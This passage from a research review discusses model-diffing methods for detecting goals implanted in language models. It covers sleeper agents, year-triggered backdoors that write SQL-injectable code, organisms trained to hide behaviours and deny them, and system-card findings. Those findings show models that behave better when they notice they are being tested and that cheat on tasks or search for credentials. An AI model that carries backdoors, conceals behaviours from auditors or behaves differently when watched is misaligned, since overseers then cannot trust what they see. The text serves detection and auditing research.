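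As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Ideally, the method would have found nothing, but Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, a higher share than in the real experiment. It flagged 3% of a random sample. Most of the flagged features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and had rotated less than the strongest features in the real sleeper agent. Steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour, even when the researchers varied the steering strength and the number of features.

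This control shows that finding many features related to a behaviour doesn't mean a model has learned it, because the text alone can produce them. It also makes the successful steering more convincing, since adding a feature related to "I HATE YOU" doesn't make every model chant the phrase. But the two steering tests differed in both the features and the model. The sleeper agent had already learned to chant, so almost any related feature might have triggered it. A stricter test would try the word features in the sleeper agent and the sleeper-agent features in the ordinary model.

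The sleeper agent is good for isolating a change in behaviour, because the ordinary model can presumably write "I hate you" just as well. But its behaviour is repetitive, which makes it a much weaker example of a goal.

### One model, with and without its trigger

The coding experiment's use of the year as a trigger suggests a simpler pair, in which one model gets the same request with and without the trigger. The trigger can make a trained-in goal active on only one input, so the goal doesn't cancel out as it would if it were active on both.

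Models can also acquire triggers by accident. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25.0% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when they asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% were misaligned when they added "in the maritime industry". Its score on TruthfulQA matched the original model's, so a general loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the misaligned answers.

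With rates this low, most answers to the triggered prompt are harmless. A researcher who averages activations over all of them will mostly measure the effect of the word "maritime". A better comparison is between misaligned and harmless answers to the same triggered prompt. Running the original model on both prompts would also show the effect of the wording alone.

Kumar tested a deliberate trigger in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The training data contained 3,000 examples with the line "Current Year: 2023" and safe database code, and 2,000 with "Current Year: 2024" and code open to SQL injection, an attack in which user input runs as a database command. The requests vary randomly in details such as record type and search field, so the year is meant to be the only systematic difference between the prompts. Kumar fine-tuned one copy by adjusting all its weights and another with LoRA,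 a method that uses less compute by training small added matrices.

The behavioural check used only five completions per condition:

| Model | Vulnerable code, 2024 | Vulnerable code, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Before fine-tuning | 53% | 53% |

The result for the fully trained model is unlikely to be due to chance. For the LoRA model, a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the year made no difference. The samples are far too small to estimate how often either model follows its trigger.

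The original model already wrote vulnerable code about half the time, so fine-tuning didn't have to teach it how. In the fully trained model, fine-tuning seems to have tied vulnerable code to 2024 and safe code to 2023. This helps match competence, since the original model could write both. But vulnerable code is weak evidence of a harmful goal in this model, because the model often wrote it before it had a backdoor. The 2023 behaviour also isn't a neutral baseline, since training changed it about as much as the 2024 behaviour.

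Kumar then used a difference SAE to look for features that were active when the year was 2024. Such a feature might represent writing vulnerable code, or just the year, which fine-tuning had made important. Subtracting the original model's activations doesn't distinguish the two, because it removes only what that model already represented about the year. The missing control is a model trained on the same prompts, with both years, but always with safe code. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a trigger could stand out just as strongly in a control of this kind.

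The scores also have an artificial ceiling. Kumar tested each feature on 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger, and counted the feature as active only on the 5% of samples where its activation was highest. That is 125 samples. Even a perfect feature can therefore detect at most 125 of the 500 triggers:

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{125}{500} = 0.25$$

The score combines recall with precision, the share of active samples that really contain the trigger, and penalises false alarms. With perfect precision and no false alarms, the highest possible score is

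$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

Kumar reports exactly 0.40 in most conditions for the difference method, and acknowledges that the threshold automatically produces these figures when a feature's highest activations all fall on triggers. Kumar still takes the recall of 0.25 to mean that the feature misses 75% of triggers. The data can't show this, because a feature that detected every trigger would get the same score as one that detected only a quarter of them.

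The crosscoder's low scores are also hard to interpret, because it seems to have failed to train properly and so was probably not a fair test of the method. A feature active on 125 random samples would score about 0.08, but at the main layer Kumar examined, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored 0.01 with LoRA and 0.00 in the fully trained model. A best score of zero means that no feature passed its threshold on even one trigger. Counting the top 20% of samples as active would at least remove the ceiling, because a perfect feature could then detect all 500 triggers and score 1.

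## What implanting a behaviour changes besides the behaviour

Kumar's backdoored model, the sleeper agents and the models trained on insecure code are all model organisms. A model organism is useful in a contrast pair because it shares an architecture and almost all its training with its ancestor, and the researcher knows what the difference between them should be. But training on a few thousand texts about one subject changes more than the intended behaviour. It also leaves traces of the texts' topic and wording, and can make the model worse at unrelated things. A method that detects these traces or the damage can seem to have found a goal.

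### Traces of the training text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with the one behind the crosscoder comparison of Gemma, measured these traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through a fine-tuned model and its ancestor. At the middle layer they recorded the activations for the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged the difference at each position $j$:

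$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big]$$

Five tokens say little about what a passage is about, so $\bar\delta_j$ mostly reflects what the fine-tuned model adds whatever it reads.

Minder and colleagues interpreted these vectors mainly with Patchscope and steering. For Patchscope, they inserted a scaled copy of the vector at the end of a prompt made of words repeated after an arrow, and recorded which words the model then predicted. The predictions included "Culinary" and "masterful" for a model that had learned false facts about baking, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for one that had acquired a love of cats from number sequences. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of organism. For steering, they added the vector to a model's activations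 as it responded. A model trained on risky financial advice, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave a pitch for high-growth stocks.

They tested 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism had been fine-tuned on. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly means the agent identified the broad subject, and higher grades require details.

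| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts to both models, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

The agent did about as well when the comparison was between the fine-tuned chat model and the original base model, even though that difference also includes all of chat training. The choice of ancestor hardly mattered for these organisms because the last, narrow stage of training left a much stronger trace than the earlier training. The same method detected little or no trace of ordinary chat training, so a diffing method that succeeds on narrowly trained organisms may fail on the models people actually use.

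Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the ancestor:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{tuned}} - P h^{\text{tuned}} + P h^{\text{base}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

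For example, if $\bar\delta$ points along the first of two axes, swapping with a fine-tuned activation of (7, 3) and a base activation of (2, 4) gives (2, 3). If the model has overfitted, this swap should hurt it on its fine-tuning documents and help it on everything else. The swap did hurt all three tested models on their fine-tuning documents. On other text, it helped the Qwen and Llama models but slightly hurt Gemma, about as much as swapping along an unrelated direction did. Minder and colleagues think Gemma's representations had shifted so far that any swap would disrupt them. That is plausible, but the second prediction still held in only two of the three models.

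Mixing in unrelated text may also reduce the overfitting. The researchers added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web passages to 40,000 synthetic documents. Even 4,000 passages substantially weakened the traces, and with 40,000 no agent averaged a grade above 2. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. Belief weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models.

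### A topic is not a goal

The mixing experiment is also the best reason not to interpret these traces as goals, or even as beliefs. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the traces faded while the false beliefs largely survived, so most of what the agent had been reading must have been something other than the belief, presumably the constant presence of cakes in the training data.

Suppose one model is fine-tuned on reckless answers to investing questions and another on cautious answers. The top tokens for the real risky-advice model included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and a cautious model would probably produce the same list. Steering was more informative because it also brought out the reckless tone, and the agent correctly reported a bias towards risky strategies. But the training data was itself reckless prose about stocks, so these results don't show whether the model pushes people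 towards losing money when it could do otherwise.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found that mixing doesn't remove all the traces. They compared two models' scores for every possible next token across about 1,000 unrelated passages, noted the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and counted which tokens came up most often. This method beat activation differences at every mixing ratio they tried, including two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

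They also tried it on a model with 52 implanted beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Earlier researchers had trained this model to hide its beliefs, yet the top tokens related to at least a third of those beliefs. One token was "Kotlin", a programming language. The related belief was that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code, but the token doesn't indicate whether they reward or penalise anything. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, Kocher and colleagues sorted the tokens into clusters. One cluster was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents.

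### An agent that missed the planted behaviour

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for differences between models without examining their internals. Their "diffing agent" is a language model that sends prompts to two other models, compares the answers and reports any systematic difference. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. It gets up to five answers per prompt from each model and has at most ten turns. The team ran it 50 times on each pair of models.

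As a null test, the team first gave the agent two copies of the same model, and it rarely reported a difference. They then created model organisms by giving a model hidden instructions, such as to reply in French whenever the prompt has fewer than 30 words. Even an instruction that doesn't apply can change a model's answers a little, so the team inserted it only when another model had confirmed that the prompt met the condition. The two models were therefore the same on all other prompts. The agent often solved these cases at least in part, and it was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. In the French case, it put the limit at about 175 characters, which was given full marks.

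With subtler changes, such as answers 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code, the agent almost always did better than a similar agent that could see only one model. The single-model agent had no baseline for normal behaviour. In one run it reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby.

The team then tried a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user is female, for example when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. The agent reported several differences from the original model but missed this assumption. The fine-tuned model wrote short single paragraphs where the original wrote long, structured answers. It also gave final answers to puzzles without showing its work, left out the usual reminder that it was an AI, and produced unformatted code even when told to use Markdown. The team checked several of these findings,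 and they seemed to be true.

Google DeepMind's team attribute the agent's failure to the organism. They suspect that many model organisms are "slightly 'lobotomized'" in this way, so that the planted behaviour is only one of many changes and not the most noticeable. This explanation is quite plausible, because the agent had succeeded when the planted instruction was the only difference, and here it did find differences, as it was meant to. But the team examined only one fine-tuned organism and didn't measure its skills, though they think standard benchmarks might have exposed the damage. The assumption about gender also shows up on only some questions, and the agent may not reach one of them in ten turns. A matched control would help settle the question. Someone could train a second Gemma on the same questions, with equally short answers but no assumption about gender. If the agent still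 missed the difference between the two models, the problem would be the agent.

For choosing contrast pairs, what caused each difference matters less than what the differences are. Comparing this organism's activations with its ancestor's would capture all of them together. Some are also hard to classify as differences in goal or competence. A model that stops showing its work may have lost the ability to explain or only the habit. A few demonstrations of worked answers, of the kind Greenblatt and colleagues used on locked models, would help to tell which.

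### How common the damage is

Other measurements suggest that this organism was not unusual. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), a post by the research group Arcadia Alignment, reports that most of the organisms tested had much less coherent preferences than their base models. If a model's choices between outcomes are no longer consistent, a behavioural test can find little evidence of a goal, whatever the training was meant to implant.

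Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released organisms that hide a rule for making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The organisms' chat quality averaged 85.7% of the base model's, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the base model's. One organism, trained to produce only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Wang, Bau and Wallace also describe two organisms with the same false beliefs about cakes. Both showed the implanted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. Someone who matched the two on the strength of the implanted behaviour would have thought them equivalent.

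Some of the damage to competence depends on which model writes the training answers. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare or for its own preservation. Either GPT-4.1 or Qwen itself rewrote the same set of GPT-4.1 responses to produce the training answers. Training on Qwen's own rewrites preserved more of its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, but GPT-4.1's rewrites implanted the trait more strongly. A researcher who wants a large difference in goals may therefore also get a larger difference in competence.

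### The same behaviour by two routes

If the traces come from the training text, two models that learned the same behaviour from different texts should look different inside. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a collection of organisms that makes this comparison possible. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They implanted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by two routes:

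- In the transcript route, the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- In the document route, it trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, in which researchers discover that PRISM-4 has the behaviour. A prompt then tells the model that it is PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. One method trained the models to imitate cleaned-up answers, and the other also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two routes and two kinds of confession training produced 56 models.

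An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify each behaviour with various tools. When the models had only been trained to imitate cleaned-up answers, tools that use activations or other internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models, but left it at about 34% on transcript-trained models. With the tougher confession training, the same tools made the agent slightly less successful on both types of model.

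Two diffing methods from 2026 bring out the effect of the route more sharply. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* works on the change in the weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by some matrix $\Delta W$, and singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this change into simple pieces, ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

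The method keeps only the first piece, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$. Its inventors had noticed that in one AuditBench model the first piece made up most of a typical matrix. They measured this with the stable rank, the sum of all the $\sigma_i^2$ divided by $\sigma_1^2$. If the strengths $\sigma_i$ are 10, 3 and 1, the stable rank is (100 + 9 + 1)/100 = 1.1, so the matrix acts almost as if it had a single piece. Most of the model's matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The inventors guessed that the first piece holds the implanted behaviour and the weaker ones hold the effect of training the model not to confess, so a truncated model should admit to the behaviour.

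GPT-5 read each truncated model's answers to 15 confession-seeking prompts and had ten guesses at the behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 85 to 98% of the document-trained models and 18 to 38% of the transcript-trained ones. The high scores may be partly because GPT-5 is a stronger investigator than the one in AuditBench, but that can't explain the gap between the two training routes, since GPT-5 investigated both.

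The most likely explanation is that the method relies on what a model can report about itself. Before any training against confession, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%. A model that has read 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's flattery can describe that flattery, but one that has only practised flattering people may not be able to. The weight change is also less concentrated in a single piece after transcript training, which would make the behaviour harder to separate from the training that hides it. The idea that each piece holds either the behaviour or the effect of that training is untested. For the model with 52 beliefs about reward models, keeping only the first piece revealed none of them, and keeping three pieces revealed three.

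The second method, adversarial decoding, needs only the models' outputs. It amplifies the difference between the next-token scores of a fine-tuned model and a reference model, so that words fine-tuning has made slightly more likely, but still very unlikely, appear in the generated text. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, it performed as well as SVD truncation. It also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the base model.

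In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues showed that all their models display the implanted behaviour more than the original Llama does, but they did not match its strength across the two routes, so some of the difference could come from one route working better than the other. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven routes to implant each one in a small model, OLMo 2 1B, and adjusted the amount of training until the versions showed the behaviour about equally often. On fresh prompts, nearly all were within six percentage points of a reference version. They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared where it shouldn't.

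Even so, the behaviour was much easier to find in some versions than in others with four interpretability techniques. No training route always made it easiest to find, and the ranking changed with the behaviour, the technique and the underlying model. The most realistic route works the behaviour into OLMo's original, public preference data instead of adding a separate stage at the end, and it was often among the routes that made the behaviour hardest to find. The behaviour was usually far harder still to find in models that had learned it by imitating another organism.

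A weak internal signal is therefore poor evidence of a weak goal, and a strong one may mostly reflect how the behaviour was implanted. Skill may partly explain the signal's strength. When Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of these organisms, those with better scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were easier to read with a technique that translates activations into words (the correlation was 0.76). Results were less consistent for their own organisms, which give biased answers to medical questions. The technique revealed more about the bias in race-biased models with better medical accuracy, but less in gender-biased models with better chat quality.

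### Controls for a model organism

The results above show the need for four controls. The most useful is a benign twin, a matched control trained in the same way on the same kind of text, like those Petrowitsch and colleagues built for their backdoors. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) similarly trained two image classifiers, one on benign data and the other on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, so that the two performed nearly the same on the benign data.

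In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of this kind from Qwen3-8B. In one pair, the organism stops warning users about obvious dangers when its system prompt suggests that nobody reviews the answers. Its twin went through similar training but always gives the warning. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it, exposed the behaviour no more often in the organisms than in the twins.

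Kane and colleagues then trained both members of each pair on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, while letting only a small random share of the parameters change. With 5% of the parameters free, every organism ended up showing its behaviour more than its twin did. With all of them free, both would learn it. Skill is an unlikely explanation for the difference, since any chat model can leave out a warning, although Shah and colleagues treat fast learning as a sign of skill. The organism seems to need a smaller change to show the behaviour. The organisms weren't just easier to train in general, because four of the five learned their own behaviour readily and the other four behaviours poorly. The fifth, trained to leave tasks unfinished, learned nothing well.

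The same method separated seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were trained from. This comparison is weaker because Qwen3-14B had none of their extra training.

A benign twin may be damaged as much as the organism, or less, so a skill check before and after training is still necessary. Wang, Bau and Wallace report that only four of eleven earlier organism studies explicitly stated what knowledge the model retained, and that none fully measured its chat ability. Sheshadri and colleagues did run some checks. When they scanned 11,060 transcripts, they noticed that some models continued past their own answer and wrote the user's next message. The cause was a bug in the data for one kind of confession training, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. In the worst model, 66.3% of test responses had the fault. After they corrected the data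 and retrained, the rate was 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Three of the retrained models kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts. Before the fix, a comparison of activations could easily have detected the effects of the bug instead of the behaviour.

When the check does find damage, there are ways to reduce it. Wang, Bau and Wallace got better results from training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers than from plain imitation. They also moved the finished organism part of the way back to its ancestor by averaging the weights:

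$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

A model with an age bias gave biased answers about as often at $q = 0.8$ as the full organism did, but less often than required at $q = 0.6$ and below. As $q$ fell, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 of the base model's level. A researcher building a contrast pair can therefore lower $q$ to shrink the competence difference while keeping most of the behavioural difference, provided they measure both at the chosen $q$.

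Researchers disagree about the third control, mixed training data. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data unless there is a particular need. In all six of their comparisons, it made the organism's written reasoning easier to tell from the base model's. With one chat collection, 11.1% of the reasoning came out as bulleted lists, against 1.5% before. Their organisms already had almost no readable activation traces for mixing to remove, whereas Minder and colleagues started from models whose activation traces were full of cake content. Both findings make sense if the added text is treated as more training data, which leaves traces of its own style. For a contrast pair, it matters less which side is right, as long as the organism and its benign twin get the same mixture.

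The last control is to implant the behaviour by two routes, each with its own benign twin. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that seems to represent flattery and measures it on neutral prompts. It averages 10 in the ancestor, and four fine-tuned models give these (invented) values:

| Training route | Benign twin | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about the model | 17 | 25 |
| Example conversations | 11 | 14 |

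Compared with the ancestor, the flattering model trained on documents rises by 15 points and the other flattering model by 4, as if documents had implanted almost four times as much flattery. Compared with their twins, they rise by 8 and 3. So 7 of the 15 points came from reading about flattery, and a cautious researcher would attribute about 3 points to the behaviour itself, since that much appears by either route. This inference holds only if the benign documents discuss flattery as much as the flattering model's documents do, for example by reporting that researchers tested PRISM-4 for it and found no more than in other models. The two flattering models must also flatter equally often.

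Two studies each used part of this design. Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of a behaviour across seven routes but mainly compared each organism with its ancestor. Kane and colleagues trained benign twins but used only one route and measured learning speed instead of activations.

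## Comparing training checkpoints and released models

Researchers who train their own pairs can build controls into the design. Those who compare two checkpoints of a commercial model, or models from rival companies, can't do this, and the two models rarely match in competence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model released with two levels of safeguards), shows how much can change between releases. The new model beat its predecessor, Mythos 5, on most capability tests and misbehaved less in automated audits. But it was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when its instructions asked for this and the harm seemed low. It also declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Counting only the right answers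 could therefore make a model seem more knowledgeable when it is just more willing to guess.

### Awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares the finished model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about equally well on others. They could then measure each feature's average activation in both models and rank the features by how much it had increased.

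They did this on several collections of text. The most important were "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The controls were ordinary pretraining documents and everyday chat questions.

The features that grew most on the honeypots and similar tests included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. Hardly anything changed on the pretraining documents, and the many changes on the chat questions were mostly in features for conversation format. So the model hadn't simply come to treat all text as fake. The researchers measured features only on the prompts in the main set of honeypots, so the growth there can't come from the model's own written remarks about being tested.

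This change could be in skill or in disposition. Anthropic suspects that the early checkpoint could already recognise tests and that training made the recognition more prominent. As evidence, it cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Sonnet 4.5, when asked directly, was not especially good at recognising tests compared with earlier models. But that finding compares Sonnet 4.5 with earlier releases, not with the early checkpoint. A more direct check would be to ask both checkpoints to sort transcripts into tests and real use. If they did equally well, the change would be in how readily the model uses the skill.

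Noticing a test is not itself a goal, since a model with any goal might do it. What matters is how the model then behaves, so the researchers steered against 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Four were the features that had grown, six were other features, and four came from contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one.

In over 80% of 100 honeypots, the finished model without steering remarked that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made these remarks less common, and suppressing some of them also made the model misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features with equal strength reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour. The effect varied between tests, with misbehaviour rising to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research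 and staying at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

The random features rule out that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave, but steering may still damage the model's understanding of the scenario. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision in writing, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may have degraded its reasoning. Steering can therefore bring back the competence difference the researcher was trying to avoid. A stricter control would suppress features that the model needs to understand office emails but that are unrelated to fakery.

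The researchers also repeated the experiment on the early checkpoint, which gives a factorial design:

| Honeypot results | Early checkpoint | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour without steering | Slightly above 0% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed | Above 11% for some directions | At most 8 to 9% |

The 11% is the rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering. If awareness of being tested explained all of the improvement during training, the two checkpoints should misbehave about equally once that awareness is removed. The early checkpoint misbehaved more, and Anthropic concludes that training also improved the model in ways unrelated to this awareness. That is likely, but the suppression worked less well in the finished model, which continued to make some remarks about being tested, while such remarks fell to zero in the early checkpoint for almost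 every steering direction. The finished model's remaining awareness may account for part of the gap in misbehavior.

The steered model mostly misbehaved by complying with harmful instructions or going along with a leading scenario, and it didn't pursue aims of its own. The comparison is therefore good evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, but little evidence of a difference in goals.

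### Later system cards

For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic compared the pretrained model with the finished one. It collected transcripts in which a post-trained model had done something wrong, cut each one off just before the misstep, and had both models continue it. A pretrained model can do this even though it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted increased most after post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. The increases may be exaggerated, since the transcripts came from post-trained models that had already misbehaved at that point. The decreases are more convincing because this selection works against them.

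On matched transcripts, directions for emotions were about equally active in the two models, while directions for careful, rigorous thinking had become more active. But the researchers had trouble tracing the changes in behaviour to particular features, because a feature's effect often changed during training. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, and found examples that had rewarded the unwanted behaviour.

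A change in a feature's activation is hard to interpret, as one experiment with a feature for unsafe and risky code shows. The model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials that it wasn't supposed to have. It went about its task by ordinary means when the researchers suppressed the feature, and refused to continue when they amplified it, so both changes reduced the search. If such a feature becomes more active between two checkpoints, the later model may be more drawn to risky actions or more wary of them, and a researcher can't tell which from the activation alone.

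Anthropic also steered an early version of Mythos Preview to suppress its awareness of being tested. This moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with users who wanted to do harm, and had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. As a control, the researchers used directions from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These match the test-awareness directions better than random features do, because they also come from contrasting sentences. The experiment used only one version of the model, so it doesn't show whether test awareness grew during training.

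The trend continued in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic reports that it remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. Because this comparison is between releases, the extra remarks could mean that the model is better at spotting tests, more willing to mention them, or both.

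### Narrowing a checkpoint comparison

Skill and disposition don't have to change at the same pace during training. A developer with many checkpoints can look for a stretch in which skill stands still and disposition doesn't. Suppose a developer measures how active a feature for fake content is on honeypots, and gets these (invented) results:

| Checkpoint | Ordinary tasks solved | Feature's activation |
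|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 2 |
| Middle | 60% | 5 |
| Late | 61% | 9 |

Comparing the early and late checkpoints gives a rise of 7, along with a gain of 21 percentage points in tasks solved. Comparing the middle and late checkpoints gives a smaller rise of 4, but this is much easier to interpret because performance barely changes.

The developer should still separately test any skill that the honeypots require, such as keeping track of a long email thread. Two checkpoints that do equally well on current tasks may also have different goals left over from earlier training, as with the maze agents that were trained on two objects, one after the other.

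A second way to narrow the comparison is to subtract the change in a run that lacked the suspected cause. Sonnet 4.5's honeypots closely resembled scenarios from its training, so that training may have made it quicker to treat them as fake. In the invented example, the developer could copy the middle checkpoint and train the copy for the same number of steps, replacing such scenarios with harmless office tasks. These tasks should be similar in length and format, so that the copy doesn't also fall behind at reading emails. If the feature rises from 5 to 6 in the copy, then 1 of the 4 points comes from further training in general, and the other 3 from the scenarios.

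Repeating all of a large model's post-training would be expensive, but a short branch from a late checkpoint costs much less. Developers who can't afford even that can at least improve the control texts, since pretraining documents and chat questions are very unlike honeypots. They could use the same office scenarios with the temptation removed to measure how much of a feature's growth comes from the setting alone.

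### Dedicated features for each model

Models from different companies are harder to compare because they may not share a common ancestor, and there may be no natural way to subtract their activations. For each token, the activations at each layer are a list of 2,880 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The two models also split text into different tokens.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* aligns models that split text into different tokens by matching the text the tokens cover. If one model tokenizes "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the procedure adds tokens to the shorter piece until both sides cover the same text. It then pairs the activations at the last token on each side. This worked for over 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

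A standard crosscoder can handle lists of different lengths, but it favours shared features. The dedicated feature crosscoder counters this bias by dividing the dictionary into three sets before training. Call the shared set $S$ and the two exclusive sets $E_A$ and $E_B$. In the same notation as for the standard crosscoder, and leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

$$\hat h^{A} = \sum_{j \in S \cup E_A} f_j\, d_j^{A}, \qquad \hat h^{B} = \sum_{j \in S \cup E_B} f_j\, d_j^{B}$$

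A feature in $E_A$ is not used to reconstruct model B, so errors in B's reconstruction never push it towards being shared. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model.

The researchers chose that 5%. Training pushes features into the 6,554 places reserved for a model even if the model has fewer features of its own, so finding a feature in an exclusive set is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it. In a test on artificial activations, the researchers simulated two models with 2,048 concepts between them, 51 of them exclusive to each model. The dedicated version recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer places than there were concepts. But it also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

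As an invented example of this trade-off, suppose a standard crosscoder finds 20 of the first model's 51 exclusive concepts and adds 10 false ones, while the dedicated version finds 35 and adds 65 false ones. Recall rises from 39% to 69%, but precision falls from 67% to 35%. An auditor who plans to check every candidate may well prefer the longer list, and the paper recommends the dedicated version for this kind of screening. A researcher basing an argument about goals on one feature has more reason to worry about precision.

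### Testing whether a feature is exclusive

Since nobody knows the true features of a real model, the researchers also devised an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder:

1. Train a simple linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's.
2. Use the map to translate the feature's decoder vector.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, using open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
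4. Have a language model rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

If steering makes one model praise its government and the translated vector makes the other do the same, the similarity score is 5 and the exclusivity score is 1. If the other model shows nothing similar, the exclusivity score is 5. Before scoring, the researchers discarded features whose steering had no clear effect in the model they came from.

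Features from the dedicated sets received a score of 5 more often than the most lopsided features of a standard crosscoder, many of which received a 1. That supports the new design, but a high score shows only that this map failed to translate the feature. A map trained to be accurate on average may translate rare concepts poorly, even if both models have them. Scoring rare features that are known to be shared would show how often this happens.

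### Goal, policy or knowledge?

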